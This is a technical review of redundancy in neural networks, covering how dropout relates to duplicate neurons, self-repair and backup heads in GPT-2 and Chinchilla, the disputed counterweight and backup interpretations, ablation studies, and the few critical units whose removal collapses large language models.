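BERT and XLNet, the two models in Dalvi and colleagues' clustering study, used dropout at a rate of 0.1 during training, as did GPT-2. More recent language models mostly don't use it. Chinchilla and the Pythia models were trained without dropout, and the papers on the Llama models don't mention any. Dropout is mainly used to prevent overfitting, which is a greater risk when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. According to *No Train No Gain* (2023), BERT went through its training data about 40 times, whereas large language models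 typically go through theirs only once.

Dropout could therefore have contributed to the redundancy in BERT and XLNet, but a rate of 0.1 is low for the amount that the clustering study reports. Keeping 15% of the coordinates means keeping about one in seven, so if the others were all copies, there would be about seven copies of each piece of information. Two copies already reduce the chance of losing all of them to 1 in 100, and seven reduce it to 1 in 10 million. For a readout that adds up the copies, going from two to seven lowers the variance from 0.056 to 0.016, which is some benefit but uses five more coordinates for every feature. Morcos and colleagues' argument also suggests that a rate of 0.1 would produce much less redundancy than this.

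BERT's published code applies dropout to the initial embedding, the attention weights, and the output of each attention layer and MLP just before that output joins the residual stream, but not to the hidden neurons inside the MLPs. Dropout creates at most indirect pressure to duplicate those neurons, so it is a poor reason to expect many copies.

Once an output has joined BERT's residual stream, it doesn't go through dropout again on its way to later layers. The figure of 28% for 12 layers assumes a new loss at every layer, so it doesn't describe information that stays in the stream. Dropout does encourage writing each feature to several coordinates or from more than one layer. Either would make the residual-stream coordinates that Dalvi and colleagues studied more redundant. But the stream also carries values forward, which makes coordinates in different layers similar even without dropout.

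Because dropout removes whole coordinates, rotating the residual stream affects training, and features may come to align with particular axes. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output* reports that this can happen in a toy model, with at least three patterns depending on the dropout rate. BERT's coordinates may therefore be less arbitrary than the general argument about rotation implies, and correlations between them somewhat more meaningful.

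Models without dropout can be redundant too, although dropout could still increase redundancy. Llama-2-7B has thousands of highly correlated pairs of MLP neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B can lose any one of its six "an" neurons with little effect. Researchers have found self-repair in a Chinchilla model. In the image classifiers that Nanda and colleagues studied, changing the strength of dropout made almost no difference to how many neurons a probe could do without.

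Comparing models that differ only in dropout would help show how much dropout contributed to the duplicate neurons in BERT. Researchers have already trained suitable BERT and Pythia models at different dropout rates, with a single pass over the data. The models without dropout did better at predicting text and on several language tasks. The researchers also compared how easily the models could be edited, but not how similar their neurons were. Nobody appears to have repeated Dalvi and colleagues' clustering study on such a pair of models.

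A repeat of the experiment would need to cluster neurons within single layers, because the residual stream can create duplicates across layers. It would also need to include the MLPs' hidden neurons as well as the coordinates of each layer's output. If dropout causes copying, the model trained with it should have more pairs of highly correlated neurons within each layer. If dropout instead spreads each feature over more neurons, the correlations might hardly change, but deleting any single output coordinate should do less damage to the features that depend on it most.

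## Do self-repair and backup heads show that networks keep spare parts?

A network could also be redundant in a way that correlations between neurons don't reveal. One component could do a job while another stays mostly idle and takes over if the first fails. Self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablated one, looks like an example. If it came from spare parts, it would be hard to reconcile with superposition.

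### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

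Three attention heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, do much of the final step, which is to attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To ablate them, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is right but keeps information about grammar. The gap between the two logits shrank by only 5%, because several other heads had started to copy the name. These backup name movers contribute much less when the regular ones are working.

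A second change partly offset the ablation's effect. Two "negative name movers" lower the correct name's logit in the intact model, but they lowered it less after the ablation.

In a brief test, Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in whole MLPs. GPT-2 Small still did the task well after losing any single MLP except the first, but failed after losing all the MLPs that follow the first. Removing one part at a time can therefore make each part look dispensable, even if the model fails when it loses them all together.

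OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with dropout, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this caused the backups.

### The Hydra effect: repair without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one attention layer or MLP at a time, replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts.

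For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose some of their input.

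Part of the explanation was that another attention layer contributed more. For example, layer 20 did so when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

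After ablations in earlier layers, most of the response came from attention. At layer 23 of 32, where the response was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less than they did without the ablation.

One model that self-repairs after training without dropout is enough to show that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to GPT-2 Small's backup heads. The two models also differ in size and training data, and the researchers tested them on different tasks.

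The result is also puzzling because a model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so any parameters it uses for repair seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would act as a kind of "natural dropout" and favor networks that can compensate for the loss. They call this a conjecture and didn't test it.

### The same measurement for two different things

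Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. (This is Neel Nanda, not the Vedant Nanda who studied random subsets of neurons.) They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where both changes refer to the logit of the correct next token. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that logit. Ablating the head changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

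They measured this in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, on the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it more than made up for removing the head, so the model did better without the head.

The definition doesn't distinguish a component that replaces a lost signal from one that stops cancelling it. The first row of the table below is an example from Rushing and Nanda, with the head's contribution set to 1. The second row is a hypothetical counterpart.

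| Role of the later component | Head, intact | Later component, intact | Total, intact | Later component after ablation | Total after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels part of the head's signal | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces the head when it fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both rows, the head's direct effect falls by 1 and the total falls by 0.3, so the self-repair is 0.7. Only the second row shows redundancy, because 70% of the signal survives there and none survives in the first. McGrath and colleagues use two simple equations to make the same distinction, calling the first case erasure and reserving "self-repair" for the second. Their figure of 70% combines both cases.

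### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair doesn't involve any component taking over. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation shortens the stream, S falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything left in the stream grows. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

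change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair under the formula, although the outputs of all other components are unchanged. The network has no copy of the lost signal and has only amplified those outputs.

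The last-layer heads in Pythia-160M allow a clean test of this. Attention and MLP run in parallel in each Pythia layer, so only LayerNorm comes after these heads. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. The type of ablation mattered. Setting one such head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been helping.

They roughly estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Some tokens gave extreme percentages, so they limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% before averaging. The average would also be 30% if LayerNorm offset the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest.

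Other self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, comes from neurons that stop cancelling a signal once it is gone, as in the first row of the table. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron responsible for the most repair usually had a negative effect on the correct token before the ablation and a less negative one afterward. A few neurons could account for a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the last MLP's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

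These neurons are not dedicated to repairing that head. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. About 40% of the neurons in a model's last layer also changed their effect slightly, in ways that mostly cancelled out, so the few large changes are only part of the response.

Attention heads can do the same thing. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) examines head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers. The head mainly lowers the logit of a token that appears earlier in the text when the model is about to repeat it. This describes 80% of cases in a sample of the text where the head has the most influence. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the head has less to suppress, so it suppresses less. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one setting the paper studies. The head also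 lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, so it is useful even when there is nothing to repair.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and many components refine it. The first head that can do a task does it and writes a signal to the stream that the task is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing, so a later head that can do the same task does it instead.

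Some of their results fit this idea well. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even without ablation. They also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. One head in GPT-2 Medium responds to its own output. When the researchers added three times that output to the head's input, its direct effect shrank.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that networks don't repair the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token. They also point out that some circuits need several different heads to act in a fixed order, which doesn't look like repeated improvement of one guess.

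If the hypothesis is right about name movers, GPT-2 Small is redundant in the sense that heads in different layers can do the same operation. But the backups would be ordinary working heads whose task happens to be done already in this kind of sentence, rather than spare parts reserved for a failure.

### Counterweights or backups?

Two papers disagree about what these later components do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) describes them as dormant backups that an ablation activates. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that they were already responding to the signal, mostly by working against it, and that an ablation only releases that opposition rather than activating anything.

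#### Varying the strength of an ablation

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They used pairs of statements that differ in one fact. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons with a large effect on the answer. They then set each core neuron to a chosen value *v*. If *m* is the midpoint between its normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one, the dose is

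dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 gives it the value it takes for the other statement.

On this scale, ordinary ablations may not remove a signal at all. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner (the numbers are invented). Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the false statement, it is a dose of 4, which strengthens the existing signal.

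Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict at different doses. Most units were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions in the output of attention heads or MLPs. For 68 of them, the contribution E depended reliably on the dose and roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core signal is neutral, and the slope γ is the effect of the core signal through that unit. The slope was negative for 52 units, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for 16, which it calls relays.

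One counterweight is a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, with an own contribution of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. By the formula, it lowers the margin of the correct verdict by 2.95 in the intact model, by 1.79 when the core signal is neutral and by 0.63 when the signal is reversed. The formula for self-repair would count these changes as repair, although the neuron lowers the margin in all three cases. Other counterweights do start to raise the margin, but nearly half of the 68 units change sign only at doses beyond −1, which are larger changes than replacing one statement with the other.

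The straight line is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is almost gone. After fitting the lines, Ahmad and colleagues tested two new doses, and the lines' typical error was 9% of a unit's range. But the new doses lay between the old ones, and joining the neighboring measurements predicted the new responses better than the fitted lines did. The response is therefore smooth and close to linear, but slightly curved.

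Each measurement is also an average over about 480 to 600 pairs of statements. If a unit switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be close to a straight line.

Ahmad and colleagues also checked LayerNorm and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited. This doesn't contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because the audit covered only three units, each in a different model, and replaced neurons' values instead of deleting components. Deletion tends to shorten the residual stream, while replacement may lengthen it. They say that the audit doesn't apply to deletions. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation therefore goes further than their evidence, because ordinary ablations can still produce repair through LayerNorm.

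#### Looking for parts that matter only after a failure

Gong and colleagues start from a group of heads known to do a task. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known group, and rank the heads by how much more the second ablation changes the output. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

They tested this on the name movers in GPT-2 Small, counting the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified as the right answers. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score computed only from the intact model. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. The method is less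 precise at the top of the list, where only four of the first eight heads were known backups.

The same paper breaks down the compensation in a way that helps to separate backups from other responses. The table shows how much each group of heads directly adds to the right name's lead over the wrong one:

| Heads | Intact | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
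| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The model's overall lead for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The remaining heads gained 2.27, about half of it from the known backups. The other half came from heads that had, on balance, been reducing the lead. These include the two negative name movers, so some of this gain came from heads reducing the lead by less than before, though the totals don't show how much.

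The backups' own share looks like redundancy. Removing the name movers alone reduced the lead by 0.28, and removing the backups alone reduced it by 0.30. Removing both groups reduced it by 1.30, more than twice the sum, so the model can lose either group with little effect, but not both. If the backups only cancelled a signal, removing them alone would have increased the lead. Even with both groups removed, the model chose the right name in about 71% of sentences, so other parts of the network were also contributing.

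#### How far the two papers disagree

The measurements are more alike than the descriptions. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise is almost linear, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. The effect was already above zero before any weakening, and the backups directly contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them.

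Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the same circuit. They varied two of the name movers and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven of these, including five backup heads, followed the law, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the apparent backup was the release of an existing counterweight.

A negative slope can't distinguish a backup from a cancelling component, because both rows of the earlier table produce one. As the head's signal falls from a dose of 1 to 0, the cancelling component contributes 0 − 0.7 × dose and the backup contributes 0.7 − 0.7 × dose. The slopes are identical, and only the "own" term differs. One of the seven heads is the third regular name mover, which supports the right name in the intact model. As a group, the backups also supported the right name both before and after the ablation. For these heads, the negative slope means that the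 name movers' output reduces their support for the right name. The copy-suppression head, which works against the right name, has by far the strongest slope.

The law therefore describes how later components respond but doesn't establish whether they are redundant. The papers still differ on how common each case is, and neither can establish this for language models in general. Ahmad and colleagues used one true-or-false task and one circuit. In the true-or-false task, they chose units whose output weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" and "wrong", and they note that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to units chosen this way.

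Gong and colleagues had a list of known backups for only one task in one small model. In further tests on GPT-2 Small, covering four kinds of heads, they compared their ranking with a direct measure of how much each head repaired. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

They also tested induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, in eight other models from six families. Nobody has independently identified backups for these heads, so the researchers compared the heads their method selected with randomly chosen ones. The selected heads supported the behavior better in all eight models, but a simpler choice, the next-strongest induction heads in the same model, did better still in three. The results suggest that overlapping heads are not unique to GPT-2 Small, but don't show how much of any model consists of them.

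### Could superposition cause self-repair?

McGrath and colleagues mention that others have suggested superposition as a cause of self-repair, but they don't explain how it would work. Superposition could cause self-repair in at least two ways, and in either case self-repair would be a symptom of crowding rather than a sign of spare capacity.

One possible explanation for self-repair is that later components correct interference. Suppose the directions of two features overlap by 0.3. Whenever the first feature is active with strength 1, it adds 0.3 to the readout of the second. A later neuron could learn to detect the first feature and subtract 0.3 from that readout. If a researcher ablates the component that writes the first feature while the second is inactive, the interference and the correction both disappear, and the second feature's readout stays at zero. Measured on that readout, the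 ablated component had a direct effect of 0.3 and the network repaired all of it. But that effect was an error, and the neuron that corrected it doesn't duplicate the ablated component.

Accidental interference probably can't explain most of the reported cases of self-repair. Researchers have mainly measured self-repair on the correct next token or the model's top answer, while accidental interference should fall mainly on other tokens. Rushing and Nanda also selected the tokens where a head helps the correct answer most.

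The repair itself could also be accidental, but that doesn't fit heads whose loss the network repairs on average across many tokens. A later neuron may respond to an ablation only because the direction it reads happens to overlap with the missing signal. Such overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive, so they should worsen the damage about as often as they reduce it.

The weights are also evidence against pure accident. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core neurons write with the direction each later unit reads. The closer the match, the more strongly the unit tended to respond, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. For the strongest counterweight in Gemma-2-9B, the match was 34 standard deviations above the average of 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Chance overlap between crowded directions would not produce such a match, so training must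 have connected that neuron to the core signal. The connection could serve to correct interference, or it could have an unrelated function, such as keeping the model from being overconfident.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether superposition causes self-repair. One way would be to train small networks with several layers on the same task, varying only how sparse the features are. The networks with sparse features should develop superposition and the others should not. If it does cause self-repair, the networks with sparse features should show more self-repair than the others.

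### Repair between layers and copies within a layer

Self-repair can't show that neurons in the same MLP layer repeat each other, because it never happens between them. They all compute their outputs at the same time from the same input, so ablating one doesn't change the others' outputs. Only later components can respond.

Duplicate neurons would not produce self-repair by themselves. Suppose two identical neurons each add 0.25 to a logit. If one is ablated and nothing later responds, the logit falls by 0.25, which is exactly the direct effect that was removed. Self-repair is therefore zero, even though the surviving neuron still carries all the information. This makes self-repair a poor test for duplicates, since it could be absent from a layer full of them and large in a layer that has none.

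Backup heads also don't use up space the way duplicate neurons would. A neuron that only repeats another can't represent anything else, but a backup name mover has other uses and can also copy a name when necessary. A crowded network can share components between jobs in this way.

Of these studies, the work on core neurons comes closest to testing for copies of a neuron. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core neurons' values with those from the opposite statement and measured the margin between "true" and "false", summed over both statements. Changing one neuron removed 53% of that margin in Llama-3-8B, and changing two removed 54% to 57% in the other three models. A swap reverses the signal instead of just removing it, so if the margin responds linearly, removing the signal would remove about half as much, or roughly a quarter of the margin.

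That is still a large share for one or two neurons. If many interchangeable neurons carried the verdict, changing one of them would make little difference. But in the three models where Ahmad and colleagues examined the margins separately, the average answer remained correct for both true and false statements after the swap. The rest of the network must have carried enough information about the statement to outweigh a reversed core signal. That information could have come from copies of the same signal or from separate evidence about the same fact, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

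## What happens when neurons are ablated?

Removing a single neuron rarely shows why a network can do without it, because four explanations all predict little damage: the neuron has duplicates, later layers repair the loss, features share neurons, or the neuron is irrelevant to the task. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a whole cluster of correlated neurons is removed, which features are damaged, and whether later components respond. The table gives the predictions for a network whose weights stay fixed. An asterisk marks a prediction that experiments have at least partly tested.

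| Explanation | One neuron removed | Whole correlated cluster removed | Which features suffer | Do later components change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate copies | Little or no loss while a copy remains* | The copied feature disappears | Only the copied feature | Not while enough copies remain |
| Repair by later layers | Less loss than the neuron's direct effect* | Less loss than the cluster's direct effect, up to a limit | Those that later components can't restore | Yes, in a way that offsets the loss* |
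| Features sharing neurons | A small loss* | About the same loss as from equally many random neurons | Many unrelated ones, each slightly* | Slightly, with no systematic offset |
| Neurons irrelevant to the task | No loss on the task* | No loss on the task | Those the task doesn't need* | Not in ways that affect the task |

If one copy of a feature is enough for later layers, removing copies changes nothing until the last one is gone. But later layers usually add up their inputs, so removing one of 20 copies weakens the feature by 5%, which matters only where a threshold or a close decision depends on that 5%. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so they fall into one cluster, and removing that cluster destroys the feature. Other features stay intact because pure copies carry nothing else. Later components should not change as long as enough of the feature still reaches them.

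If later components repair the loss, the damage from ablating a neuron is smaller than the neuron's direct effect. The damage from ablating a cluster should also be smaller than the cluster's direct effect, unless the repairing components depend on the cluster too or can't offset so large a loss. The features that suffer are those that later components can't restore. Repair is the only one of the four explanations that requires later components to change.

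In the constructed layer, all 10,000 features share all 768 neurons, so removing one neuron takes away 1/768, or 0.13%, of every feature's signal. The neurons are almost uncorrelated, so any cluster of them would be nearly arbitrary, and removing any 20 would take away about 2.6% of every signal. The later layers receive slightly noisier input, but nothing causes them to offset the loss.

Removing a neuron that a task doesn't need leaves performance on that task unchanged, and so does removing a cluster of such neurons. The removal damages features that the test doesn't cover. Later components may also change, but not enough to alter the answers.

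### Why a small average effect settles little

Ablations that raise the average loss by the same amount can damage a model in very different ways. Suppose removing neuron A raises the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 and has no effect on the others, while removing neuron B raises it by 0.0002 on every token. Both raise the average loss by 0.0002, but the model depends heavily on A for a few inputs.

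Zhou and colleagues scored each of their 365 kinds of scene separately because a large loss on one kind barely changes the average. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one kind of scene by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, the average falls by only 0.14 points.

Gains on some prompts can also offset losses on others. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that removing some neurons increased the correct answer's average logit lead but lowered accuracy. It suggests this happened because the lead grew a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

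In the same study, a model achieved 80% success at addition with all but about 1% of its MLP neurons held at their average values. The other 99% contribute little to addition, but this doesn't show that they duplicate each other.

Some neurons matter only for certain inputs, such as the French-text neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' study. Zeroing it barely affected performance on other text, so someone testing only in English would have concluded that it was removable. The damage on French was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. More neurons may share the work in the larger model, or it may have split French into narrower features, but two models are too few to tell.

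If neurons are shared, by contrast, removing one of the three "social security" neurons should make that phrase harder to detect, along with many unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons for all 21 compound words they tested. Averaging the effect of an ablation over ordinary text could miss these losses in detection.

Removing units one at a time can hide the importance of a group, as with the MLPs of GPT-2 Small. Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.43. Selective units may be unimportant, or several units selective for the same class may compensate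 when one is removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the single-unit result but found selectivity beneficial when units were removed cumulatively.

Some of the robustness that Morcos and colleagues measured looks like sharing rather than copying. Networks with batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activity during training, withstood the removal of many more units. Their units carried more information about the classes overall but were less selective for single classes, which copying wouldn't require.

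### When a probe and the network disagree

A retrained probe can recover from a deletion that a fixed readout can't, as in the four-neuron code. The clearest measurement comes from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the BERT clustering. They trained a probe to tag English parts of speech from the activations of a translation model, and ranked the neurons by the probe's weights. Then they kept only a tenth of the neurons and tested the probe both with its old weights and after retraining:

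| Neurons kept | Accuracy with old weights | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | n/a |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The retrained probe makes even the least useful tenth of the neurons seem almost sufficient for tagging, whereas the fixed probe fails almost completely on the same neurons. Like the fixed probe, the network's later layers can't adapt to a deletion. However, the retrained probe may just be recognizing many of the words, since choosing each word's most common tag scores 91.6%.

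The disagreement can also go the other way, because a probe can read information that the network never uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) could zero about 400 of the 768 residual-stream coordinates after layer 2 of a multilingual version of BERT, and 200 to 300 after layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors.

This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. The researchers didn't hide any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had just read. They also changed only the vectors of words with the grammatical property being studied, which left the rest of the sentence intact.

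A second intervention showed that a model can use a coordinate even when ablating it does little harm. Zeroing 50 coordinates related to grammatical gender in Spanish caused errors on only 1% of words. But when Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 coordinates towards values typical of the other gender, the error rate was 49%, and for 37% of words the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. A redundant signal would behave this way, because the other coordinates can supply the gender when 50 are set to zero but can't outweigh 50 that strongly indicate the wrong gender. The shifts were large, up to eight times the average difference between the genders, so they don't show how much the model normally relies on these coordinates.

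### Neurons that recur across models

Some neurons matter far more than others, so the result of an ablation depends on how researchers choose which ones to remove. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for neurons whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in separately trained models. They expected these neurons to carry the most important information.

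In an English-Spanish model, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked of the top encoder layer's 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons lowered the score by only 2 or 3 points. In the 2018 study by Dalvi and colleagues, which used a similar ranking, zeroing the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) also lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, but zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5.

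The top neurons in such a list can nearly form a cluster. In one of Bau and colleagues' rankings, eight of the ten highest neurons mainly tracked a word's position in the sentence, which explained between 63% and 92% of their variance. Zeroing neurons from the top therefore removes several sources of the same information together. These neurons need not be copies of each other, since one neuron's activation could rise steadily through the sentence while another responds only near its end.

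Bau and colleagues also removed directions that combine many neurons. Removing only five lowered the score by 15 points, about as much as zeroing 50 single neurons. Many of these directions identified particular words. Information about words therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, as expected if features share neurons, while information about position seems to be concentrated in fewer.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports the same contrast in transformers. Ablating neurons that recur across separately trained models raised the loss much more than ablating the others, which often had a negligible effect. But features common enough for every model to learn also affect average loss the most, so the other neurons could be redundant, or they could carry rare features that differ between models.

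### Polysemantic Dropout

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) used ablation to detect questions outside a model's specialty. They reasoned that a specialized model represents familiar material more redundantly, so its answers to familiar questions should survive the loss of more neurons. They tested two medical models built on Llama 2, one specialized in eye care and the other in mental health.

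For each question, the study listed the 30 most active neurons in one layer at the last token of the model's answer. Its algorithm refers only to a layer's activations, so these neurons could be MLP neurons or residual-stream coordinates. The study switched them off cumulatively, five at a time, and used another language model to judge whether the answer's meaning had changed. The share of neurons removed before the meaning changed is the model's dropout tolerance for that question. Unlike ordinary dropout, which removes random neurons, this method targets the most active ones.

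Removing a small number of neurons often changed answers, even to familiar questions. When up to 30 neurons were removed from layer 7 of the eye-care model, 91% of its answers changed, compared with 74% for layer 15 and 56% for layer 22. In a separate test on layer 15, removing up to ten neurons changed 59% of answers. These results don't fit a general claim that a layer can lose neurons with little effect, although removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons might change far fewer answers.

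The evidence that familiar inputs are more redundant is mixed. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a score ranks an unfamiliar question as less familiar than a familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. Using tolerance in a single layer as the score gave 0.69 to 0.73 for the mental-health model but 0.48 to 0.58 for the eye-care model, which is close to guessing.

The full method did much better, at 0.83 to 0.96. It compares each question's tolerance with those of known familiar questions to get a p-value, then averages the p-values over three layers. But using the p-value without averaging raised the eye-care model's score in layer 7 from 0.53 to 0.77 on one set of questions. Converting tolerance to a p-value doesn't change the order of the questions, so it shouldn't improve the ranking by itself. The gain may come from how the methods treat answers that never changed. The full method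 may be a useful detector, but its success isn't clear evidence about redundancy.

Multiple-choice questions made up about 41% of the questions whose answers changed within ten removals, compared with 10% of those that needed more than 30. Low tolerance to removals may therefore partly reflect how easily an answer switches from one option to another.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports another test on medical questions, in which ablating the most active 1% of neurons lowered performance by 20% and ablating the most active 5% lowered it by 62.6%. Models fine-tuned on medical text were more resistant to ablation than their base versions, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning BERT on one task makes its last layer highly redundant for that task.

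### Models that a handful of units can cripple

Models have a few units they can't lose, so any general claim of redundancy has to allow for exceptions. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for these units in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed the top-ranked units one by one until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between.

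Zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough to severely impair the language models tested. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400, and the model produced gibberish. Most of these critical units are in the MLP outputs, so they appear to be coordinates of what an MLP adds to the residual stream rather than hidden neurons.

In two small Llama models with four critical units each, Qin and colleagues removed every combination:

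| Critical units removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

This is almost exactly what we would expect if the units were duplicate copies, with little loss until the last one is removed. But the units may not carry any feature of the text. LayerNorm, or a similar step, rescales the residual stream by its length before each layer uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four coordinates each have the value 1,000 and all the others together have a length of 50. The total length is about 2,000. Removing three of the four reduces it to about 1,000, so the other coordinates double after rescaling. Removing the fourth reduces the length to 50, so the rest become 40 times as large as in the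 intact model. The collapse would be as sudden as with copies, even if the four coordinates carried no information about the input.

Another of Qin and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. Zeroing the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.9 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 26. If the signs carried important information, reversing them should do more damage than zeroing the units. Reversing the signs doesn't change the length of the vector, which depends only on the size of its units.

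Qin and colleagues reject normalization as the cause because they found no change in any layer's normalization values, and because removing normalization from one layer at a time didn't prevent the collapse. Neither test is conclusive. Zeroing large coordinates should change the vector's length, so a difference of exactly zero in every layer suggests they may have compared the layers' fixed normalization weights instead. The second test left normalization in place in all the other layers.

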